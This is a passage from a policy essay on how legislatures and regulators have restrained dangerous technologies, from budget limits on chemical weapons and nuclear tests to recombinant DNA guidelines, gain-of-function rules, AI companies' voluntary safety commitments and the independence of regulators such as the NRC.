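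The Senate acted through the next military budget. In July 1969 its Armed Services Committee struck out the money for developing new lethal and incapacitating agents, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme*. On August 11 the full Senate voted 91 to 0 to add controls on chemical and biological agents, as Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 62* records. The final text, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), set these terms:

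- Every six months the secretary of defense had to report what the department had spent on chemical and biological agents, and explain why each expense was necessary.
- The department could not spend money on moving these agents to or from a base, or on testing them in the open air in the United States, until the secretary had found this necessary for national security and health officials had had a chance to review the hazards.
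- Congress had to receive notice 10 days before a shipment and 30 days before a test. Governors along the route also had to receive notice.
- The department could not store or deploy the agents in another country without telling its government.

The president could overrule the health officials and could suspend all of these terms during a national emergency he had declared himself. The law therefore made the program more visible and harder to run, but did not end it.

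Nixon signed the law on November 19. Six days later he renounced biological weapons altogether and limited the work to defensive research. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes what he was giving up, including a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the test range in Utah.

The spending limits did not force Nixon's decision. His administration had started reviewing its policy in May, partly in response to questions from Congress but before the Senate committee cut anything. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests two other motives. Defense planners may have feared that poorer countries would build germ weapons as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons, and the government was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon also kept his nuclear weapons, so he gave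 up fairly little. Congress probably deserves more credit for making the issue urgent than for the decision itself.

American budget law also had no effect on the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 1996, but the limit on funding for transport and open-air testing is still in the U.S. Code.

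### Anti-satellite weapons

In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter would launch at a satellite. Both superpowers relied on satellites to warn them of a nuclear attack, so a weapon that could disable the other side's satellites might make a crisis more dangerous. The Soviet Union had its own anti-satellite weapon but had stopped testing it.

Congress first banned the American tests until March 1, 1985, and then allowed up to three (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Before a test against an object in space, President Reagan had to certify that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. He did so on August 20 (Reagan Library, 1985), and on September 13 the missile destroyed an aging research satellite.

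By then the House had voted 229 to 193 to forbid such tests unless the Soviet Union resumed its own, while the Senate wanted to allow three more. The two chambers had to agree before the Pentagon could get its money, and in December 1985 the House's position largely prevailed. The ban covered only tests against objects in space, so in 1986 the Air Force aimed two of the missiles at the infrared light of stars.

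Congress renewed the ban, which held for three years. In 1988 the House voted 205 to 197 against making it permanent, but the administration had already given up its test plans, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* reported. The Air Force ended the program the same year. It is hard to justify funding a weapon that cannot be tested against a real target, and this one had also become expensive. Ending the program did not prevent the United States from developing another weapon that could destroy satellites. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with an interceptor it had developed for missile defense.

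### The halt to nuclear tests

The United States had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices by 1992. That August, Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell proposed an amendment to the bill that funded the tests. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992), would have stopped all tests until July 1993. It would then have allowed at most 15 over about three years, mostly to check new safety features in warheads, and none after September 30, 1996. The president would have had to send Congress a plan each year and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution against it.

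Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana objected that most American warheads lacked modern safety features and that adding them required tests. He put a list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980 into the record. None had caused a nuclear explosion, but in several the conventional explosive had gone off. The amendment partly met his objection by reserving most of the permitted tests for safety.

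The Senate approved the nine-month halt in nuclear tests by 68 votes to 26, with 17 Republicans in favor, despite a White House veto threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The House agreed in September by 224 to 151. President George H. W. Bush then dropped the threat. A senior Republican explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill* that he did so because the same bill funded the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project in Texas, and he needed Texas to win re-election. Bush would probably have vetoed the halt if it had been a separate bill. He lost the election, and Congress canceled the collider in 1993.

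The bargain over Texas got the clause past the president, but it does not explain why a majority voted for it. Earlier attempts had failed for years, and Representative Mike Kopetski, who supported the halt, credited the collapse of the Soviet Union with winning the deciding votes.

President Clinton extended the halt and never used the 15 tests. Instead, the government began checking its warheads with computer models and "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce a nuclear explosion. The halt became easier to sustain because the weapons laboratories now had another way to do their job and a budget for it.

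### The 1999 treaty vote

Clinton also wanted to make the halt permanent and international. He signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear explosions, and sent it to the Senate. Many Republicans doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable forever without testing. On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting present.

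A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, while a condition on spending needs only a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. The 68 votes for the 1992 amendment would also have been enough to approve a treaty, but Republicans had since taken control of the Senate.

Testing did not resume after the treaty failed, because rejecting it left the existing policy in place and no president asked for money to change it. But a spending condition can be expected to last less time than a treaty, since Congress can repeal it in the next year's bill. This one also lifted the prohibition if another country tested after September 1996, as India and Pakistan did in 1998.

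### President Trump's call to resume testing

On October 29, 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. A few days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the president meant tests without a nuclear explosion, but the White House had not confirmed this as of December, according to *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* (Kimball, 2025). American officials have since accused China, as well as Russia, of secret tests with very small yields, which both countries deny.

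The 1992 law no longer prevents a nuclear test. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a new defense bill would end the moratorium on testing, but the wording it quoted was the old exception that applies if another country tests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reproduces the same wording from the 1992 law and calls the present moratorium voluntary.

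The remaining obstacles are time and money. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, so preparing for a full test would take two or three annual budgets, and Congress could refuse the money in any of them. But the weapons agency has had no separate fund for test readiness since 2010 and pays for it out of broader programs, one of which had a $4.2 billion budget request in fiscal 2026. The early preparations might therefore not need Congress's specific approval unless it explicitly prohibits them. The president can also declare a national emergency and waive many of the legal requirements that slow a test.

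Several members of Congress have tried to restrict explosive nuclear tests by law. Senator Ed Markey proposed denying money for them for one year, and Representative Dina Titus of Nevada, where the tests would take place, proposed prohibiting them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Front and Center* (2025). Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) sets the strictest procedure. It would require 180 days' notice and a law approving the test, with the support of two-thirds of the Senate. This would restore the 1992 default and make it harder to override.

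None of these proposals had become law by the summer of 2026. In June, Representative Pat Ryan withdrew a testing amendment in the House Armed Services Committee (Salem, 2026, *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*). The Senate committee took up none of the proposals. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, reported that some Republican offices had instead considered better preparing the Energy Department for very small explosive tests.

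As of early December 2026, the United States had still not conducted an explosive nuclear test. On September 30, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the warheads, announced an underground blast that used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' tests. In November, Bolt (2026) reported in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* that Luckey, a defense entrepreneur, wanted testing to resume to learn how well modern technology would survive.

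It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to Congress, because the weapons agency advised the White House that it did not need explosive tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that Russia and China would learn more from a new round of testing than the United States would, because the United States has already done far more tests.

### Money that legislators could not see

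Legislators can refuse to pay for a program only if they know it exists. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and nearly all of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it would buy. The War Department drew on broad wartime accounts with names such as "expediting production". In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, asked about an enormous plutonium plant under construction in Washington State. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. In 1944 Stimson and the army's leaders briefed a few senior members of each chamber, who then helped get the money approved without a debate.

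The secrecy had a good reason, since Germany might have learned of the project from an open debate. But it also left almost nobody in Congress able to question the spending once the fear of a German bomb had faded.

Britain built its bomb in much the same way in peacetime. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build it. The group did not include Hugh Dalton, who ran the Treasury, or Stafford Cripps, the two ministers who had questioned the cost. Parliament learned of the program in May 1948 from a brief answer to a question about defense research. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the bomb without telling Parliament.

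In the 1970s British governments hid another nuclear program, Chevaline. It modified the warheads and decoys on Britain's submarine missiles so that they could get past the defenses around Moscow. Conservative and Labour governments both paid for it, and most ministers knew little or nothing about it. The defense secretary, Francis Pym, disclosed it in January 1980, when the cost had reached about £1 billion, up from an early estimate of around £175 million. High inflation accounts for part of the increase. The House of Commons committee that audits public spending complained that Parliament had never had a chance to examine the project.

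Even with full information, the Commons might not have stopped it, because in Britain only the government can propose spending, and its majority usually approves. The Commons last rejected a government spending request in 1919, when it refused to pay for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. Disclosure would still have revealed the rising cost while ministers could do something about it.

The American case of Total Information Awareness differs because some of the legislators who publicly ended the program also helped part of it survive in secret. The Pentagon's research agency started the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to search huge collections of government and commercial records, such as travel and credit card purchases, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. In early 2003 Congress barred the program's use against Americans without further approval and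 threatened to cut off the money unless the Pentagon explained the program. The Pentagon sent a report and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. That September Congress cut off the funds and closed the office in charge.

But the same law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, under a classified annex to the budget. Reporters later found that at least two parts of the program had moved, under new names, to a research group at the National Security Agency. A few members of Congress had agreed to the arrangement, so the executive had not defied Congress. Most of the public, and probably many of the legislators who voted for the law, thought Congress had ended the program.

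### Why the budget reaches only part of AI

All of these programs depended on public money, but the development of frontier AI mostly does not. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Much of that went to data centers for AI, and some to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The Manhattan Project would cost somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money, which is about what these four companies spend on capital projects in a month.

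Congress can still refuse to pay for military AI or for AI research in government laboratories, but AI companies would go on training their models. Safety conditions on research grants have had more effect in biology, because many university laboratories cannot work without the grants.

Congress can influence AI companies somewhat through government purchases. It could forbid agencies to buy a model unless the developer had passed an outside audit or reported its safety incidents. A company that complied to win the contracts would probably not build a separate, less carefully developed version for everyone else. But the government is a small customer compared with the rest of the market, so a company that found the terms too strict could give up the contracts. The executive branch also writes most contract terms and may want fewer restrictions on a model, as in the Pentagon's contract dispute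 with Anthropic.

Taxes can affect companies that sell nothing to the government. In 1912 Congress used a tax to eliminate matches made with white phosphorus, a chemical that destroyed the jaws of factory workers. Members were unsure whether the Constitution let them ban the matches, so they imposed a tax of two cents per hundred, which made the matches too expensive to sell. Manufacturers switched to a safer chemical, and people kept buying matches. A tax on very large training runs could similarly slow AI development, but developers have no equally good substitute, and some of the work might move abroad.

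Congress currently encourages construction through the tax system. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. Congress could deny this deduction to AI developers that don't submit to audits. It can pass tax changes through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws in practice need 60 votes. That procedure excludes provisions that are mainly about policy rather than revenue, so a detailed safety condition might not be allowed.

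Public land and electricity are the closest equivalent to an appropriation, because a company can't use them until the government gives permission. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, supplies electricity to a large AI data center in Memphis. Congress could attach safety terms to such leases and power contracts. Companies can avoid the land terms by building on private property. Public power is harder to replace, though some developers have installed their own gas turbines.

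Refusing money can also loosen limits on a technology, because a safety agency, like a weapons program, stops without public money. If Congress told an agency to inspect AI developers but did not pay for the inspectors, the developers could go on working without inspections. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a safety law could weaken it by leaving the staff who enforce it out of the next year's budget.

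## Rules made under the threat of legislation: genetic engineering and virus research

An agency that pays for research can make safety rules a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Scientists and companies can also write rules for themselves. They may do so because they think the work is dangerous, but also because they expect legislators to impose stricter rules otherwise. Such rules are quicker to change than a statute, and the people who write them usually understand the technology. But those people have a reason to make the rules only strict enough to satisfy legislators, and to drop them once legislators lose interest.

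### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known example concerns recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with other genes and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991).

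By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. That summer, scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines.

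Berg's committee could not punish anyone who ignored it, but scientists seem to have complied. Roy Curtiss, at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments he had under way and argued for tighter restrictions.

### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. Around 60 came from outside the United States. Berg chose the guests, and 16 journalists attended on the condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

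The scientists disagreed about how dangerous the work was and whose experiments should face the strictest rules. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson had signed the call for a pause but now wanted to end it. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted a partial solution called biological containment, which meant using weakened organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory. This made agreement easier because it gave the scientists a way to do the experiments.

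On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say. One described how a court might hold a laboratory liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the research. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH a few months later, recalls that these warnings made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The organizers spent the night writing a statement that allowed most experiments to resume with safeguards and ruled out a few. The conference approved it the next day with about four votes against. The day after that, a new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

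### The NIH guidelines

NIH published full guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) notes that the guidelines also required biological containment, using weakened strains of *E. coli*. They prohibited the release of engineered organisms into the environment and some of the most dangerous experiments.

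The guidelines applied to researchers with NIH grants, who could lose their funding if they broke the rules. Companies did not have to follow them. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, the Harvard biologist George Wald complained that researchers could avoid the rules by taking private money.

Enforcement also depended on somebody noticing a violation. A local citizen complained to NIH that Harvard researcher Charles Thomas was doing experiments that needed a higher containment level than his laboratory had. Investigators concluded that he had essentially followed the guidelines but had not obtained NIH's approval.

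### The bills of 1977

Asilomar increased politicians' interest in the subject. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts thought the scientists "were making public policy" in private, according to *Germ line gene editing*. He held hearings two months after the meeting. Time's *Doomsday* quotes a critic who compared the scientists to arsonists forming their own fire brigade.

By the spring of 1977 nearly everybody involved expected a federal law. Kennedy's bill was the strictest of the main proposals. It would have created a national commission to license laboratories and send inspectors, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the commission's 11 members would not have been biologists. In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida proposed to extend the NIH guidelines to everyone and let the health secretary enforce them.

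Scientists lobbied hard against the Senate bill. At the 1977 Gordon Conference, 137 participants signed a letter against rushed legislation, four years after the same annual conference had warned about the risks of recombinant DNA research. One microbiologist objected that the bill would give lay people too much authority over research proposals (Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*).

The scientists also had new evidence. About 50 specialists had met that summer in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an organism that causes epidemics. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* mentions tests on human volunteers that supported this view.

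Harvard wanted a federal law, as long as it overrode stricter local rules such as Cambridge's ordinance. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA," which hired a lobbyist. Kennedy wanted to let local governments set stricter rules than the federal government, so the two sides could disagree about the law even if they agreed on the safety rules.

In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House health subcommittee, Zimmerman also blames procedure. He writes that nobody in the debate wanted a safety standard other than the NIH guidelines, but the bills contained so much administrative detail that amendments overwhelmed the committees. He proposed a simpler bill that would apply the guidelines to everyone for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 fine. Fredrickson supported this proposal, but by June 1978 Kennedy was reportedly losing interest in his own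 bill. Congress passed none of the bills. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments.

The NIH guidelines probably contributed to the failure too. Most of the research was already under some control, so a member who disliked a clause could vote against the bill without leaving the technology unregulated.

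### Were the guidelines a success?

The accidents that people feared did not happen. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) wrote that many people had come to consider the early estimates of risk exaggerated. Scientists started with strict precautions and removed the ones they didn't need as they learned more, which is how a flexible rule should work. A statute with fixed containment levels would have been harder to loosen, although the House bills would have let the health secretary revise the levels.

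However, the absence of accidents is poor evidence that the guidelines prevented any. If the Falmouth specialists were right, most experiments with K12 would have been safe without them. The better argument for the guidelines is that nobody knew this in 1975, and a few years of precautions were a fairly small burden.

Some critics thought NIH had relaxed the rules for the wrong reasons. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said NIH was weakening them without scientific criteria and had no program to measure the risks. He also suspected that the agency's director wanted the changes in place before Congress could pass a law. NIH denied that politics was involved and said the proposals were older than the legislation. But NIH funded the research it regulated, so the suspicion was reasonable even if the decision was correct.

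Other critics thought the scientists had asked too narrow a question. During the Asilomar meeting, a group called Science for the People distributed a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public could take part. The conference did not formally discuss it. The organizers had limited the agenda mostly to laboratory accidents, which left out at least two other subjects:

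- **Weapons.** A Soviet delegate told the conference that scientists could remain united in a politically divided world. But the secret Soviet biological weapons program later used genetic engineering.
- **Commerce.** Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

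Showing that a laboratory strain is harmless does not settle either of these questions, or whether the public should have had a vote. The scientists were good judges of the risk from K12, but this gave them no special authority on the other questions.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The reassuring evidence about K12 does not apply to research that starts with an organism that already causes disease. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

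In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Congress did not vote on this pause or on any of the policies that followed it.

| Year | President | Policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | No new federal money for certain experiments on three kinds of virus | NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 |
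| 2017 | Trump | A health department committee reviews the riskiest projects before funding | The 2024 policy was due to replace it |
| 2024 | Biden | One system for reviewing a wider range of pathogens and experiments | Trump ordered a replacement the day before it took effect |
| 2025 | Trump | Suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous | Still in force until agencies carry out the 2026 policy |
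| 2026 | Trump | A ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" | Agencies have until January 2027 to carry it out |

Some changes built on earlier policy. The 2017 framework followed guidance from the Obama administration, and the Biden administration's 2024 policy extended it. The sharpest break came on May 5, 2025, when President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Universities had spent a year preparing for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), and were due to start following it the next day. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that he implied such research could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

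The White House missed its deadline by more than ten months. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy and saw no practical reason for the delay. In the meantime researchers faced a suspension without permanent rules. The Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) counts 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

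The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on July 20. It forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. If the risk is less clear, a single review body must examine the project before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

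The policy covers any biological agent that fits its definition, while earlier policies relied more on lists. The definition could cover a danger that nobody thought to list, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM 2026, its formal statement). The policy allows purely computational research, including the design of new agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government list.

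The policy has nearly the same gap as the 1976 guidelines. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research and report risky projects, even privately funded ones. The government gives other institutions only "strong encouragement" to do so and a warning about future funding. In a footnote, it acknowledges that stopping all of this research in the United States would require a statute. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress established by law. It controls who may possess listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work.

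NIH is also replacing its old guidelines. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy covering all biohazards that pose a risk to human health. The policy would apply to every project at an institution that receives any NIH money. NIH asked for suggestions on how to encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily.

Congress has considered making review permanent. The Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Senator Rand Paul, would create a board to oversee federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) lists no action after September 2025. The board would be harder for a new president to abolish than a policy, but it would still have no authority over privately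 funded work.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The restraint on recombinant DNA held for several reasons. Scientists around the world stopped the same experiments at the same time, so few lost ground to rivals. The full pause lasted only months, and researchers could see how it would end. Most American laboratories depended on federal grants. Scientists get credit by publishing, which makes it hard to hide a forbidden experiment for long. A stricter law also seemed likely for most of the period. Later experiments could test whether the fears were justified.

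AI companies began making safety commitments as governments started to discuss regulation. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House, among other things, that they would test their models before release. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. Anthropic said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. There was no penalty for breaking the promise.

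On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) provides for risk reports and external review, and makes recommendations for the whole industry.

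Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable. Harvard biologists had a similar complaint in 1977, when local restrictions stopped their work and a California laboratory made a discovery they thought they could have made. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause is mainly useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment without ever having stopped training because of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment, and that some call AI companies' safety commitments in general worthless.

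Most of the conditions that helped in biology were missing for AI. AI companies rely on private money, so no public funder can cut them off. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped training a model. A pause could cost billions of dollars, and there is no agreed test for when to end it. The threat of a strict federal law was also weak in February 2026. However, only a few companies can build the most capable models, so coordination should be easier than it was among hundreds of laboratories in 1975.

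The NIH guidelines helped make a law seem unnecessary, whereas the AI companies' voluntary frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These laws give some of the companies' promises legal force. But a law that only makes a company follow its own framework would not have kept Anthropic's pause commitment in place, because Anthropic could have rewritten the framework first. Someone outside the company would also need the power to reject the new version.

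## Independent regulators

When a legislature wants someone outside a company to judge the company's safety, it usually gives the job to a regulator, a specialist public body that writes detailed rules, issues licenses and inspects. The statute sets the goal and leaves the details to people who can follow the technology. Legislators may also want to keep regulators away from daily politics, because a president or minister who needs good news before an election may press them to approve something too soon.

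In the United States, a body with this protection is called an independent agency. It usually has several commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent to fixed terms that end in different years. No party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Under a for-cause removal rule, the president may dismiss a commissioner only for a stated reason, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended for-cause protection for most of the agencies that had it.

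### Accountability to the law or to the president

Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes both sides of the argument. Rebecca Slaughter, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, said that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits". In her view, a regulator answers to the statute, the evidence and the courts. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, replied that no agency can be independent because everything has to belong to one of the three branches of government. He sees regulators as answering to the president, who answers to the voters.

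Burnham's view has the advantage that voters know whom to blame, but it works best when the results of a decision appear within a president's term. A new reactor may run for 60 years, while a president serves for at most eight. A president who hurries the license gets credit for the new plant and will probably have left office before any accident. Slaughter's view suits rare disasters better, provided the experts are also independent of the industry.

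### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) lacked that second kind of independence. From 1954 it had to both encourage the nuclear 
industry and regulate its safety. *History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulation, says the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

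These goals conflicted whenever a safety question was expensive or embarrassing to answer. In 1965 the commission decided not to publish a new study that estimated up to 45,000 deaths from the worst possible reactor accident. The public did not see the documents until 1973. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a simulated reactor core. The commission defended its cooling rules at long public hearings, where some of its own experts testified that the rules were too weak.

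By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote it and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, write that the NRC took over licensing and safety in January 1975 and that the rest of the work went to a research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

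The split removed the duty to promote the industry, but four of the first five NRC commissioners had worked for the old commission (Geiger 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority. The recommendation is awkward for defenders of independence because it sought to make reactors safer through more presidential control.

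### Too lenient or too cautious

Critics who think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is too close to the industry often cite the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the agency's staff suspected cracks in parts attached to the reactor's lid and considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. They let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

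Other critics say the NRC is so cautious that it stopped reactor construction. President Trump's 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, points out that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that were later completed, and that it has authorized only a fraction as many since. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* adds that since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, although their procedures allow 18 to 60. No president dismissed a commissioner for this, which suggests that the power to remove commissioners for cause did little to correct neglect.

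The delays don't fully explain the decline. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. The NRC was just starting work when utilities placed those orders. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames more recent stagnation on cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing to get its first design approved. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but NuScale's first project collapsed that November because too few utilities wanted the power at the price offered.

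Both criticisms can be accurate. Detailed rules written for familiar reactors are a heavy burden for a company with a new design and a lighter one for a company whose plant has run for decades.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the same agency and the same words in the statute.

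President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy. After Humphrey died, his executor won his back pay in court. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress could protect the FTC's members from such dismissals because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress relied on the decision for decades when it created agencies.

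On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned roughly as follows:

- The Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are carried out.
- No president can do this alone, so other officials use some of the power on the president's behalf.
- The president can answer for these officials only if free to dismiss them.
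- The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, which are all executive acts.
- The president may therefore dismiss its members at will.

Roberts cited the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and Hamilton's argument that a single executive makes blame easier to assign. He also argued that an agency free of the president's control often becomes more obedient to Congress instead. The Atomic Energy Commission is a good example. A congressional committee pushed it to build more reactors and weapons.

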